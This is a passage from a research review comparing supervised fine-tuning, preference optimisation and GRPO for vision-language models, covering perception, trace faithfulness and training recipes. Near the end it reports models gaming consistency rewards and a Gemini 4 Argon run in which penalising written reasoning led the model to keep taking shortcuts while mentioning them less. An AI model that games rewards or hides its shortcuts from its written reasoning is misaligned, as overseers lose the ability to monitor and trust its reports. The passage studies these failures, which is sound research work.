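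### Evidence that the vision encoder improves

Song, Yun and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*. Most of their experiments use DPO, which they class as reinforcement learning. They built vision-language models from Qwen2.5 language models and SigLIP2 vision encoders, then trained copies on 20,000 preference pairs from MMPR, the data set made for MPO. They trained one copy with SFT on the chosen responses and the other with DPO on the full pairs. Both methods updated the whole model, including the vision encoder.

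DPO's advantage over SFT was largest on tests that depend on the image. With a three-billion-parameter language model and a mid-sized encoder, DPO beat SFT by 4.2 points on charts and text recognition and by 2.4 points on vision-centred questions. On tests of knowledge, the difference was as small as 0.3 points.

To test whether the visual features themselves had improved, Song and colleagues detached and froze the encoder and connector, then trained a simple classifier on their output to name the main object in ImageNet photographs. Such a classifier can do little processing, so its accuracy shows how much readily usable information the features contain. With a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, accuracy was 48.5% after SFT, 50.5% after DPO and 50.2% after MPO. A similar test that labelled each patch of an image gave 30.2%, 30.9% and 31.1%, respectively.

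Song and colleagues suggest that DPO sends a more precise signal to the encoder than SFT because it contrasts two responses. In one of their pairs, both responses say that a window has curtains, but one describes a floral pattern and the other plain white. To tell them apart, the model has to examine the curtains. In the examples they printed, DPO's gradients were concentrated on the part of the image the question was about, while SFT's were more scattered.

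Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 61.4% on vision-centred questions after GRPO and 58.0% after SFT. Its detached vision encoder scored 53.9% on ImageNet after GRPO and 52.0% after SFT.

Part of DPO's lead over SFT comes from the choice of training data. When Song and colleagues kept only pairs whose chosen response had fewer than 30 words, DPO's average lead over 16 tests fell from 1.9 points to 0.8 with the 1.5-billion-parameter language model, and from 1.7 to 0.5 with the three-billion-parameter one. When they instead made 80% of the responses long or full of special markers, the SFT model's average dropped from 62.2% to 53.2%, while the DPO model's held steady. SFT on unfamiliar text had probably disrupted how the model answers. The tests of the detached encoder avoid this problem because the model doesn't write any text in them.

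### Where the findings agree and conflict

Song and colleagues compare preference optimisation and reinforcement learning with SFT, whereas Wu, Lin and colleagues compare perception with reasoning before and after training. GRPO could improve vision more than SFT does and still improve reasoning more than it improves vision.

The two studies also measure different things. A classifier may detect a digit in the encoder's output even when the language model transcribes it incorrectly, so better features do not necessarily produce an accurate transcript. A two-point gain on ImageNet is also small compared with the accuracy needed to read 81 cells without a mistake.

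The reward also matters. The software that Song and colleagues used for GRPO trains a model to draw boxes around objects, so the reward measures perception directly. In the puzzle experiments, perception affected the reward only through the final solution. If Wu, Lin and colleagues are right about the reward, training on boxes should improve vision much more than training on puzzle solutions, but no one has compared the two rewards on the same model.

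Li, Li and Zhou's results are harder to reconcile with those of Song and colleagues. In the published models, SFT raised the vision score and the reinforcement learning that followed often lowered it. Those models went through SFT first, trained largely on mathematics and have noisy scores, which may be enough to explain the conflict. Moreover, the layer experiments concern the language model, so they provide little evidence about whether the encoder improved.

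### Making the response depend on the image

Perception-aware policy optimisation (PAPO), the method of Wang, Guo and colleagues, changes the training objective instead of scoring a transcript. It computes the probability of each rollout twice, once with the original image and once with a copy in which a random 60% of the patches are hidden. If $\rho$ is the first probability divided by the second, PAPO adds this term to the GRPO objective, with a small weight $\gamma$:

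$$\rho - \log \rho - 1$$

The term is zero if hiding most of the image doesn't change a token's probability. If the probability is 0.8 with the full image and 0.4 with the masked image, the ratio is 2 and the term is 0.31. Training increases the term, which pushes the model towards text that depends on the image. This requires no correct transcript or judge. However, the term also grows when a token becomes more likely with the image hidden, so the ordinary reward is still needed to make the dependence useful.

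Wang, Guo and colleagues tested PAPO on eight benchmarks. The table gives average accuracies, in per cent, for all eight and for those that depend most on the image.

| Model and method | All tests | All tests, with PAPO | Image-dependent | Image-dependent, with PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GRPO | 47.9 | 49.9 | 43.0 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | 58.8 | 61.7 | 54.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, DAPO | 52.4 | 55.2 | 49.1 | 52.9 |
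| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DAPO | 55.0 | 63.2 | 51.8 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, GRPO | 46.8 | 49.3 | 44.0 | 46.7 |

PAPO's headline gains of 4.4% to 17.5% are relative. In absolute terms, the largest is 8.2 percentage points, over the DAPO run that collapsed, and the others are between 2.0 and 2.9 points. More than half of the gain over GRPO on the 7B model comes from a single counting test, where the score rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. The other scores rose by an average of 1.3 points. However, training with PAPO led to 30.5% fewer perception errors than training with GRPO in a manual count, so the higher scores seem to reflect better use of the image.

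The added term has no upper limit, and a model can increase it without learning to see better. When Wang, Guo and colleagues raised $\gamma$ from 0.02 to 0.04 on the 3B model, average accuracy fell to 34.4%. A 7B model collapsed even at 0.02 and began inserting unrelated words into its reasoning. Penalising randomness in the model's output, both with and without the mask, prevented the collapse at 0.02 but not at 0.04.

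### Training perception before reasoning

Wu, Chen and colleagues kept the GRPO objective but trained perception in a separate stage. They started with 15,000 photographs with detailed captions and had a language model write questions about small details and spatial relations. They selected the questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly from the caption but incorrectly from the image. After 90 steps on these questions, the model trained for 375 steps on mathematics in text and 465 on visual reasoning. For comparison, they also ran the same 930 steps of training with all the data mixed.

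| Model and training | Visual mathematics | Perception |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before | 37.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mixed | 40.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, staged | 42.3 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before | 45.2 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, mixed | 49.6 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, staged | 51.1 | 80.4 |

Staging added about 1.5 points in visual mathematics and 0.7 to 1.2 in perception. It also shortened Qwen3-VL-8B's responses to the validation questions by 20.8% (445 tokens instead of 562). The model may need fewer repeated checks when it reads the image correctly from the start. Most misreadings remained, however. Among 3,044 responses from Qwen3-VL-8B, Claude found 857 with perception errors before training, 805 after mixed training and 781 after staged training.

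Wu, Chen and colleagues argue that perception has to come before visual reasoning. When they reversed the three training stages, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score in visual mathematics fell from 42.3% to 37.7%, and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 51.1% to 50.0%. But the reversed order also ended with simple perception questions, which may have weakened the reasoning the models had learned earlier. Leaving out the perception stage, which is a clearer test, lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's average on six benchmarks from 68.2% to 67.6%, while leaving out the text stage made no difference.

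They also replaced GRPO in the perception stage with SFT on the captions. After all three stages, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 37.0% in visual mathematics, no better than before training, while Qwen3-VL-8B still reached 51.1%. Perception scores were lower on both models, at 75.7% and 79.2%. The comparison changes the task as well as the method, because SFT taught the models to write captions and GRPO taught them to answer questions.

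Freezing the vision encoder throughout staged training changed either model's average score by less than one point. Most of the improvement therefore did not require better visual features and probably came from the language model making better use of the features it already had.

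## Whether the written reasoning is sound

Most of the scores so far count only final answers, so they cannot show whether training has improved a model's written reasoning. In sound reasoning, the steps are correct, agree with the image, lead to the stated answer, and reflect what produced that answer.

Suppose a bar chart shows that a bakery sold 20 loaves on Monday, 30 on Tuesday and 50 on Wednesday. The question is how many more loaves it sold on Wednesday than on Monday, and the correct answer is 30. A model can give that answer even if its trace lacks any one of the properties.

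| Missing property | What the model writes before answering 30 |
|---|---|
| Correct steps | It reads the bars correctly, then claims that the gap between the highest and lowest bars always equals the middle one. |
| Agreement with the image | It reads Wednesday as 60 and Monday as 30, then subtracts. |
| Leading to the answer | It reads the bars correctly, but works out that Tuesday's sales exceeded Monday's by 10. |
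| Reflecting what produced the answer | It subtracts 20 from 50, but would have answered 30 whatever it had written, because a caption in the prompt gave that number. |

Anyone who has the chart can check the steps, the values read from the chart and the conclusion. Researchers have to test what produced the answer indirectly, by changing the image or the text and seeing whether the answer changes, because the computation happens inside the model. Papers use "faithfulness" for several of these properties, so their results are easy to confuse.

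### Answers that contradict their traces

The clearest evidence of harm from GRPO concerns whether traces lead to the stated answers. In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SFT on about 45,000 traces from a larger Qwen model, then with GRPO on 49,000 questions, mostly about where things are in a picture. Half of the reward was for the correct answer and half for the format. GPT-5.4 judged whether each trace's conclusion matched the stated answer.

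Over 1,000 steps of GRPO, average accuracy on seven spatial tests rose from 57.7% to 65.2%. The share of responses in which the reasoning trace contradicted the answer also rose, from 7.4% to 26.1%, and reached 57.1% on one test, MindCube. In one example, the trace supports "lamp", but the model then answers "box", which is correct. Unlike the "deceptive rewards" that Yu and colleagues observed, this failure does not lower benchmark accuracy, so ordinary evaluation misses it.

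Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found a smaller change. They ran GRPO on 9,200 questions about images and videos, starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B after SFT on traces. According to GPT-4o-mini, trace and answer agreed in 85.2% of MathVista responses before GRPO and 81.3% after. On MMVU, a video test, the figures were 82.3% and 79.7%. Human experts also checked 50 responses from each test, and the number in which trace and answer agreed fell by three on MathVista and two on MMVU, which is too little to confirm the trend.

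Most of the mismatches paired correct reasoning with a wrong answer. In Video-R1, a published model with a similar training history, this happened in 18.4% of MMVU responses, while only 2.5% paired wrong reasoning with a correct answer. When the answer is wrong, GRPO penalises the correct reasoning steps too.

A second test by Huang and colleagues seems to favour GRPO. They shuffled the answer options after the model had written its trace, then had it answer again from the same trace. On MMVU, the two answers matched 31.4% of the time before GRPO and 49.8% after it. On VideoMME, another video benchmark, the match rate rose from 12.5% to 25.6%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the 12.5% must have a systematic cause. Huang and colleagues point out that traces learned through SFT often end with a letter, as in "thus the answer is (C)", and the model apparently repeats that letter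 even when it now labels a different option. A model that does this is following its trace closely, so a low score does not mean that the trace has no influence.

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, found that agreement between the written reasoning and the answer declined in their own GRPO runs on spatial and counting questions. The measurement looks reliable, since three judge models from different families gave the same verdict on 89% to 94% of examples. But results varied a lot between random seeds, sometimes more than between training sets. The reasoning contradicted the answer much less often in four closed models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, than in the open ones, so training a model to reason about images does not inevitably cause the problem.

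### What the reward leaves free

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Where to Look*, divide a response into a description of the image, $p$, and the reasoning that follows, $r$. With a reward on the final answer alone, the gradient is the average over responses of

$$R(\hat{y}, y)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(p \mid q, I) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(r \mid p, q)\big]$$

Here $I$ is the image, $q$ is the question, and $R$ is 1 if the stated answer $\hat{y}$ matches the known answer $y$ and 0 otherwise. The same $R$ multiplies both parts, just as all the tokens in a GRPO response share one advantage. A separate reward for accurate description adds a term for $p$ only. A model could describe the bars correctly, receive that reward and then reason without using the description.

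The formula assumes that the reasoning depends on the image only through the description. In a real model, every later token, including those in the answer, can also depend directly on the visual tokens. This is how a model can write reasoning that supports "lamp" and still answer "box".

The reward discourages bad traces only to the extent that they harm the answer, and they may have done little harm in Kancheti and colleagues' model. Before their training, the model scored 64.2% when it answered directly and 59.7% when it reasoned first. It could therefore earn more reward by giving its direct answer, whatever the trace concluded. After GRPO it scored 65.2%, only one point above the direct score. This is consistent with the model ignoring its traces, but the paper does not test that explanation.

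A weakness specific to SFT is that it can produce the "pseudo reasoning paths" that Chen and colleagues described. When developers select traces by their final answers, SFT can also teach unsound reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Preference optimisation on pairs like those in MMPR has the same problem.

### Misleading captions, false openings and edited images

Zhao and colleagues tested five models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. The models' answers depended on how confident the text in the prompt or trace sounded, as well as on the picture. In one test, the prompt included a caption that pointed to a wrong option. In another, the experimenters wrote the opening of the trace, asserted a wrong option in it and let the model continue. Both changes lowered accuracy substantially, but a few words of doubt, such as "but I could be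 wrong" after the caption, restored much of it. When the caption or opening was true, accuracy rose, and the same words of doubt lowered it.

A false opening pushed the probability of the correct option close to zero in VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1. SpaceR was affected much less, but often because it gave the right answer after a trace that supported the wrong one. In general, the models that best withstood misleading text also had traces that most often contradicted their answers. A model can therefore stay accurate by ignoring its trace, and a model that reasons consistently from a false start will score worse on this test.

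Zhao and colleagues also suppressed the trace by inserting an empty one. ViGoRL-Spatial scored between 1.0 and 5.2 points higher on all five tests without its trace. SpaceR gained 6.2 points on questions that need several spatial steps, where a trace should help most. VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1 changed by at most 2.3 points in either direction. Similar accuracy does not prove that each answer stayed the same, but it makes it doubtful that the traces contributed much to the answers. *ProSR* (2026) proposes a similar test for the picture, replacing it with a blank image and counting how often a GRPO model keeps its answer.

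Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, edited the images instead. The models judged whether a picture would persuade people of a message, such as "Do not smoke". The study compared three versions of each of four small models: one that reasoned without further training, one trained with SFT on traces from larger models, and one trained with GRPO. The GRPO loss covered only the answer tokens, so this training could change the reasoning traces only indirectly.

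GPT-6 Astra judged whether each trace described the image accurately. On average, 61.5% of traces passed before training, 67.6% after GRPO and 79.3% after SFT. The SFT models also had the highest agreement between trace and answer, about seven points above GRPO. This is partly to be expected, because the larger models that wrote the training traces were given the correct label first, so every training example showed an argument that fitted its answer. SFT's advantage in describing the image came from Gemma-3-4B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B did better after GRPO.

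One test checked whether the evidence cited in a trace affected the model's answer. GPT-5 turned each trace into an instruction for weakening that evidence, and an image editor carried it out. The trace passed if the model then became less confident in its original answer. Untrained models did best, and both kinds of training lowered the average score. SFT thus taught the models to mention more of what was in the picture, including details that had little effect on their decisions. Human annotators judged about a quarter of the edits unsuccessful.

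None of these studies compares the quality of traces across SFT, preference optimisation and GRPO. Kancheti and colleagues add GRPO to SFT, as do Huang and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues leave out preference optimisation. Methods such as VIGIL make DPO depend more on the image, but a better score on a hallucination test does not show that a trace's steps are correct. Lau and colleagues trained the same models on the same problems with all three methods, so scoring those models' traces step by step would allow a direct comparison.

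### Judging each step against the image

A single score for a whole trace may not show where the trace went wrong. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge model to split each trace into sentences, label each one as perception or reasoning, and check only the perception sentences against the image. The judge would check "The chart has three bars", for example, but not "so the difference is 30".

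Several judge models and two human annotators rated the same 300 responses. Claude 4 Sonnet's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.93 for sentence type, but only 0.69 for whether the sentence matched the image. A judge can easily identify a sentence as a description of the image, but it may misread the image when checking whether the description is accurate.

ThinkLite-VL, a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, made false statements in 8.4% of its perception sentences on MMVP, a test of fine visual distinctions. If each trace had five such sentences and errors were independent, about 36% of traces would contain at least one error.

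Uppaal and colleagues then tried correcting the errors without further training. A second model flagged the first false sentence, ThinkLite-VL rewrote it, and the trace continued from there. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the detector, the rate of false sentences fell to 1.7% and accuracy rose from 35.0% to 39.7%. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the rate fell to 2.1%, but accuracy also fell, to 32.0%. Removing false sentences therefore did not reliably improve accuracy. Claude 4 Sonnet did the final scoring, so the low rate with Claude 3.7 Sonnet may partly reflect agreement between related models.

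### What happens to the image in a long trace

*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* examines whether models use the image less as their reasoning goes on. The experimenters cut traces from three published reasoning models short at different points and found that accuracy rose early in the trace, levelled off and then declined. On MMStar and HallusionBench, which depend heavily on the image, accuracy at the end of the trace was more than two points below its peak, a drop that almost cancelled the benefit of reasoning.

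GPT-5 classified the wrong answers that Vision-R1 gave after full reasoning traces. It attributed 55% to perception, 33% to logic and the rest to gaps in knowledge. The paper reports that stopping earlier could have recovered many of the perception errors. It gives the share as 32% in one place and as a majority in another, which is consistent only if the 32% is a share of all errors, not just perception errors. Lucky guesses inflate the share in either case, as they do pass@k, because an error counts as recoverable if the model gives the right answer at any stopping point.

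The proposed cause is "visual forgetting". In a MathVerse example, the share of Vision-R1's attention on visual tokens fell steadily to almost nothing. Some decline is inevitable, because attention is also spread over each new token. If a model spread its attention evenly over 1,000 visual tokens, a 100-token question and its own reasoning, the visual share would drop from 91% at the start to 48% after 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Vision-R1's decline was much larger than that, but attention is only indirect evidence that a model is using the image.

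Showing the image again is a better test of the explanation. Inserting it at four points in the trace raised average accuracy by about 1.5 points over ordinary reasoning. On a set of four tests, Vision-R1 rose from 50.4% to 51.7% and VLAA-Thinker from 49.1% to 50.6%. Inserting a sentence such as "I need to see the image" raised each model's accuracy by about 0.6 points. These gains support the explanation, but they are small compared with the share of errors that GPT-5 attributed to perception.

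The paper's training method, VAPO, builds a similar check into GRPO. GPT-5 first writes true and false claims about each image without seeing the question. During training, the model judges these claims at 20 random points in its trace. Correct judgements earn an extra reward, and a claim at the end of the trace counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the start. The model receives this reward only if its final answer is also right, because otherwise it could do well on the claims by writing a very short trace.

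VAPO-Thinker-7B scored 53.8% on the same four tests, and its accuracy no longer fell late in the trace. It averaged 63.1% across four general benchmarks, against 59.9% for Vision-R1, and more than half of that difference came from HallusionBench. The two models were trained on different data, so the gaps can't be attributed to the method alone. In a more direct comparison, accuracy rose as the number of inserted claims increased from zero, which is ordinary GRPO, to 20. However, VAPO does not check the trace's own statements, so a model could judge every inserted claim correctly and still write something false, such as that Monday's bar stands at 30.

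The late decline may depend on the model and the task. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also cut traces short and found that reasoning-trained models improved steadily on MathVerse as more of the trace was kept. Later steps reinforced an early prediction more often than they revised it. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) tested four models on pairs of images, one an altered version of the other. Reasoning increased the share of pairs with both answers correct for all four models, even though 16.6% of the reasoning runs reached the length limit without giving an answer.

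### Rewards for steps and for agreement

A process reward scores the steps of a trace, and a consistency reward scores whether the trace and the answer agree. Kancheti and colleagues used both in a method called FGRPO. A single judge model scores whether the trace leads to the answer and what fraction of the trace's sentences about the image are true. Where the training data include the correct boxes around objects, a rule also scores the boxes that the model being trained draws in its trace.

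FGRPO computes a separate group-relative advantage for each score and adds them up:

$$A = A_{\text{task}} + \sum_k \lambda_k A_k$$

Normalising each score separately prevents a score with a wide spread from dominating the others. Each weight $\lambda_k$ starts at 1 and changes after every batch by 0.05 times the shortfall from a target. The target for agreement is 95%, so if only 75% of traces agree with their answers, the weight rises by 0.01. It falls again once the model exceeds the target.

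| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B after SFT | Accuracy (%) | Traces contradicting the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, answer and format only | 65.2 | 26.1 |
| GRPO, agreement and box scores added to the reward | 65.0 | 4.2 |
| GRPO, agreement and box scores multiplied into the reward | 63.5 | 19.6 |
| FGRPO, agreement only | 66.2 | 0.5 |
| FGRPO, all scores, fixed weights | 66.3 | 1.1 |
| FGRPO, all scores, changing weights | 67.2 | 1.7 |

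The full method also raised the share of accurate visual sentences from 72.7% to 86.0%. Training used a Qwen judge and evaluation used GPT-5.4, so the model had not merely learned to satisfy the judge that evaluated it. The gain in test accuracy is less secure, because more than half of it came from MindCube and scores fell slightly on two of the seven tests. Kancheti and colleagues say that simply adding the scores to the reward sacrifices accuracy, but doing so lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points and removed most of the contradictions.

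Huang and colleagues turned their shuffling test into a reward. The model earns the largest bonus if it gives the same correct answer before and after the options are shuffled. Compared with GRPO, this raised agreement between trace and answer from 81.3% to 87.5% on MathVista and from 79.7% to 82.8% on MMVU. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 points on video tests and 1.5 points on mathematics. The MMVU score on the shuffling test rose from 49.8% to 74.6%, but the reward trains the model for that test.

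### How models can game the new rewards

Kancheti and colleagues count agreement and visual accuracy only when the answer is correct. Otherwise, a model could give up on difficult questions and still be rewarded for accurate, coherent traces that lead to wrong answers. A model could still raise its score for visual sentences by adding safe remarks such as "the chart has bars".

Zhao and colleagues observed a model gaming its reward. In some of their GRPO runs, they added a caption or an opening to the trace to 40% of the spatial and counting questions, and half of these additions were true. This made the model much better at resisting false captions, but its traces still came to match its answers less often. They then gave credit only when the answer was correct and the trace supported it. In training on unaltered questions, this kept traces and answers in agreement. When the questions included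 the added captions and openings, training collapsed onto a shortcut in which the model trusted the text instead of checking it against the picture, because following the true additions was an easy way to earn the full reward.

A consistency reward also does not measure whether the trace produced the answer. A model could get 30 from the caption and then write a subtraction that ends in 30, and a judge would rate the two as consistent. Huang and colleagues' shuffling reward has a similar problem, because the model still has the image when it answers the second time and could get the bonus by ignoring its trace both times.

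Penalising what a model writes carries a different risk, because the model may keep taking shortcuts but mention them less often. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by a relative 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was assigned without access to the reasoning, the model continued to mention shortcuts about as often as before.

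The run was small, was not part of any production model and did not test visual reasoning. But a process reward that penalises visibly bad steps could have the same effect on a vision-language model. The model might keep guessing the height of a bar in a chart but stop writing that it is guessing.

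## How released models combine the methods

Developers who want the strongest model seldom rely on one method. The survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025) describes the usual approach as a hybrid that follows DeepSeek-R1. Supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning traces, called a cold start, first teaches the model useful reasoning patterns, and reinforcement learning then refines those patterns.

Most of what outsiders know about this practice comes from open models, because the leading closed laboratories do not publish comparable recipes. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) complain in *OpenMMReasoner* that few studies of SFT and reinforcement learning explain how their data was built, and the studies they cite include OpenAI's announcement of o3 and Google's report on Gemini 2.5. The closed laboratories may train their best models in a similar way, but outsiders cannot confirm this from the open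 recipes.

### Five recipes, stage by stage

*MMVistaReason*, from October 2026, is the newest recipe in the table below. *OpenMMReasoner* and *MMR1* (2025) follow the standard order of SFT and then reinforcement learning. *ReVisual-R1* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) starts training on text alone. *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a larger model, with 38 billion parameters, from the Chinese company Kunlun. Its scores are for MMMU. The other models' scores are averages over the tests each paper chose, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

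| Model and starting point | Supervised data | Later stages | Scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMVistaReason-9B, from Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 528,000 traces from three Qwen3.5 models | GSPO on two specialist copies (63,000 questions), then distillation into one model | 68.9 before, 72.3 after SFT, 74.4 at the end |
| OpenMMReasoner-7B, from Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 874,000 traces, mostly from Qwen3-VL-235B | GSPO on 74,000 questions | 42.7 before, 49.4 after SFT, 54.3 after GSPO |
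| MMR1, from Qwen2.5-VL | 1.6 million traces | Reinforcement learning on 15,000 questions | 48.7 after SFT, 52.9 at the end |
| ReVisual-R1-7B, from Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 283,000 text-only traces | GRPO on 21,000 to 26,000 image questions, then on about 30,000 text questions | 34.4 before, 47.1 after SFT, 47.7 after images, 49.6 after text |
| Skywork-R1V3-38B, from InternVL-38B | 12,000 traces from its predecessor, R1V2 | GRPO on 15,000 mathematics questions, then supervised tuning of the connector on 10,000 examples | 68.1 after SFT, 74.5 after GRPO, 76.0 at the end |

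The 63,000 questions for MMVistaReason cover both its 4B and 9B models, so each model used only some of them. The ReVisual-R1 paper gives two figures for its image questions. The starting averages for OpenMMReasoner and ReVisual-R1 are calculated from the individual scores in their papers.

In all three recipes with a known starting score, SFT produced a larger gain than everything after it. SFT came first and used far more examples, so the larger gain does not show that it is the better method. All five recipes use a cold start, which is good evidence that developers find it useful. But gains by stage cannot show what another order would have achieved, because the effect of each stage depends on what came before.

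OpenMMReasoner illustrates this dependence. Zhang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning from three cold starts, two of which differed only in that one included about 290,000 extra mathematics traces. The extra traces barely changed the average score after SFT, which was 49.2% without them and 49.4% with them. After GSPO, the averages were 51.0% without them and 54.3% with them.

The best algorithm also depended on the cold start. Starting from the checkpoint with the extra traces and using 16 rollouts per question, GSPO reached 54.3% and GRPO 51.1%, while DAPO fell to 48.9%, below the checkpoint's score before reinforcement learning. Starting from the third checkpoint, which had one trace per question and averaged 46.7% after SFT, DAPO reached 49.2% and GRPO 47.6% with eight rollouts. Zhang and colleagues chose their settings using the same benchmarks they report for the final model,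 so some of that model's 54.3% may come from picking the best of many runs.

### Many solutions or hard questions

OpenMMReasoner and MMVistaReason built their supervised sets on nearly opposite principles. For OpenMMReasoner, Zhang and colleagues started with 103,000 questions and collected up to eight correct traces for each. Using up to eight traces per question instead of one raised the average score on three mathematical tests from 50.5% to 55.2%. They trained every model until it stopped improving, so extra passes over a single trace would probably not have produced the same gain. Filtering the questions by difficulty lowered the average to 51.3%, perhaps because it also removed much of their variety.

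MMVistaReason uses only questions that Qwen3.5-4B failed in all four attempts, and keeps one trace per question. A 9B teacher attempted these questions first, a 27B teacher attempted those the 9B teacher failed, and a 122B teacher attempted those the 27B teacher failed. If a teacher produced several correct traces, MMVistaReason kept the one that made the known answer most likely, which added less than 0.3 points over picking a correct trace at random.

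Question difficulty mattered more. The 9B student averaged 72.3% with either 124,000 traces from the 27B teacher or the full set of 528,000. The 2B student scored 63.9% with the 49,000 hardest examples and 65.6% with the full set. Small students seem to need easier examples as well, although the much smaller size of the hardest set could also explain the gap.

### Text-only traces as a cold start

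ReVisual-R1's first training stage uses only text. Chen and colleagues chose text after finding that a commercial reasoning model had more difficulty with text problems than with visual ones. They tested it on 100 problems from a visual training set and 100 from a text one. It solved 96% of the visual problems, with responses averaging 821 tokens, and 75% of the text problems, with responses averaging 8,208. The text-only stage raised ReVisual-R1's score on MathVision from 26.6% to 47.9%, but its score on MathVista, which includes charts and photographs, rose only from 68.2% to 70.5%.

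Reinforcement learning on images with ordinary GRPO then lowered the average from 47.1% to 45.1%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to groups in which every response earns the same reward. Their remedy, prioritised advantage distillation, drops responses with an advantage near zero and samples the rest with a probability that increases with the advantage's absolute value. In a group with two correct responses out of eight, the advantage is +1.73 for each correct response and −0.58 for each incorrect one. Each correct response is then about three times as likely to be sampled as each incorrect one early in training, and about 47 times as likely at the end, when the sampling temperature has fallen from 1.0 to 0.3. With this change, the average rose to 47.7%.

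The team also tried other orders after the same cold start:

| Stages after the cold start | Average on six visual tests (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 47.1 |
| Images | 47.7 |
| Text | 44.9 |
| Images, then text | 49.6 |
| Text, then images | 45.5 |
| Both mixed together | 47.6 |

Training on images added 0.6 points whether it came first or second. The effect of order came from the text stage, which lowered the score by 2.2 points straight after the cold start but raised it by 1.9 after the image stage. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model should learn to connect its reasoning to images before it refines that reasoning on text. This is a rare direct test of order, but they offer no theory of why the text stage's effect depends on when it comes.

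Skywork-R1V3 inherited its reasoning from text less directly. Its predecessor, R1V2, combined a vision encoder with QwQ-32B, a text-only reasoning model, and the team used R1V2's correct traces as cold-start data for R1V3. When the team skipped the cold-start stage, reinforcement learning did not produce long traces, and training later collapsed. R1V3 also inherited a flaw from R1V2's traces. In 47 of 900 MMMU responses, its trace included a statement that it could not see the image, even though its later reasoning used what the image showed. Accuracy was 51.1% on these questions and 77.3% on the others, though these questions may also have been harder.

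The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* also compares SFT with GRPO after the cold start, using mathematics data for both. SFT on traces from the finished model raised MathVista from 71.3% to 75.9%, close to GRPO's 77.2%. On MMMU, which covers many other subjects, SFT lowered the score from 68.1% to 65.4%, while GRPO raised it to 74.5%. After reinforcement learning, the recipe ends with more supervised training, on 20 subjects. Updating only the connector, a small part of the model, raised MMMU to 76.0%, while updating the whole model lowered it to 69.7%.

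### Preference optimisation before GRPO

Chris, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained Skywork R1V2 without an SFT stage, partly because the VLAA-Thinking experiments had found that SFT could harm later reinforcement learning. They needed a cold start less than most developers because QwQ-32B already produced long reasoning traces. They used MPO and then GRPO, so preference optimisation came before online training, as in InternVL3.5.

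A separate reward model supplied the preferences. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-VL Reward*, built it from Qwen2.5-VL-7B by replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single score. They trained it on about 190,000 pairs of responses, using the same Bradley–Terry comparison as DPO but with this network's score. About 50,000 of the pairs came from human annotators who judged reasoning on mathematics and science problems. With this reward model choosing the pairs, MPO raised the MathVista score of R1V2's base model from 69.2% to 73.5%, compared with 71.8% when InternVL3-8B was the judge.

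The reward model is better at detecting hallucination than at judging reasoning. On VL-RewardBench, a test of reward models, it scored 80.0% on hallucination but 61.0% on reasoning, slightly below the unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 63.0%. It also penalises repetition heavily. Two traces for one geometry problem reached the same correct answer, but one scored 5.86 and the other −15.5, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the second trace's repeated use of "wait". This penalty may explain why MPO made R1V2's reasoning less repetitive.

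For the GRPO stage, Chris and colleagues added the reward model's score to rule-based rewards for the answer and the format. They also stored and reused responses with non-zero advantages, because the share of useful responses had fallen from about 60% to below 40%. Reusing responses kept the share above 60% but raised the MMMU score by only 0.2 points and left the MathVista score unchanged.

The table shows the trade-off they report between reasoning and hallucination. OlympiadBench consists of problems from science and mathematics olympiads.

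| Measure (%) | SFT | MPO | MPO, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 12.1 | 8.7 | 9.1 |
| MMMU | 71.6 | 73.2 | 73.6 |
| MathVista | 72.5 | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 54.6 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0 | 79.0 | 78.9 |

GRPO improved all three visual scores but raised the hallucination rate by 0.4 points. Chris and colleagues suggest that stronger visual reasoning makes a model more likely to fill gaps between the things it sees. The 0.4-point increase is weak evidence for this, especially as they do not name the hallucination test. They also give the rate after SFT as 18.4% in their text, not 12.1%.

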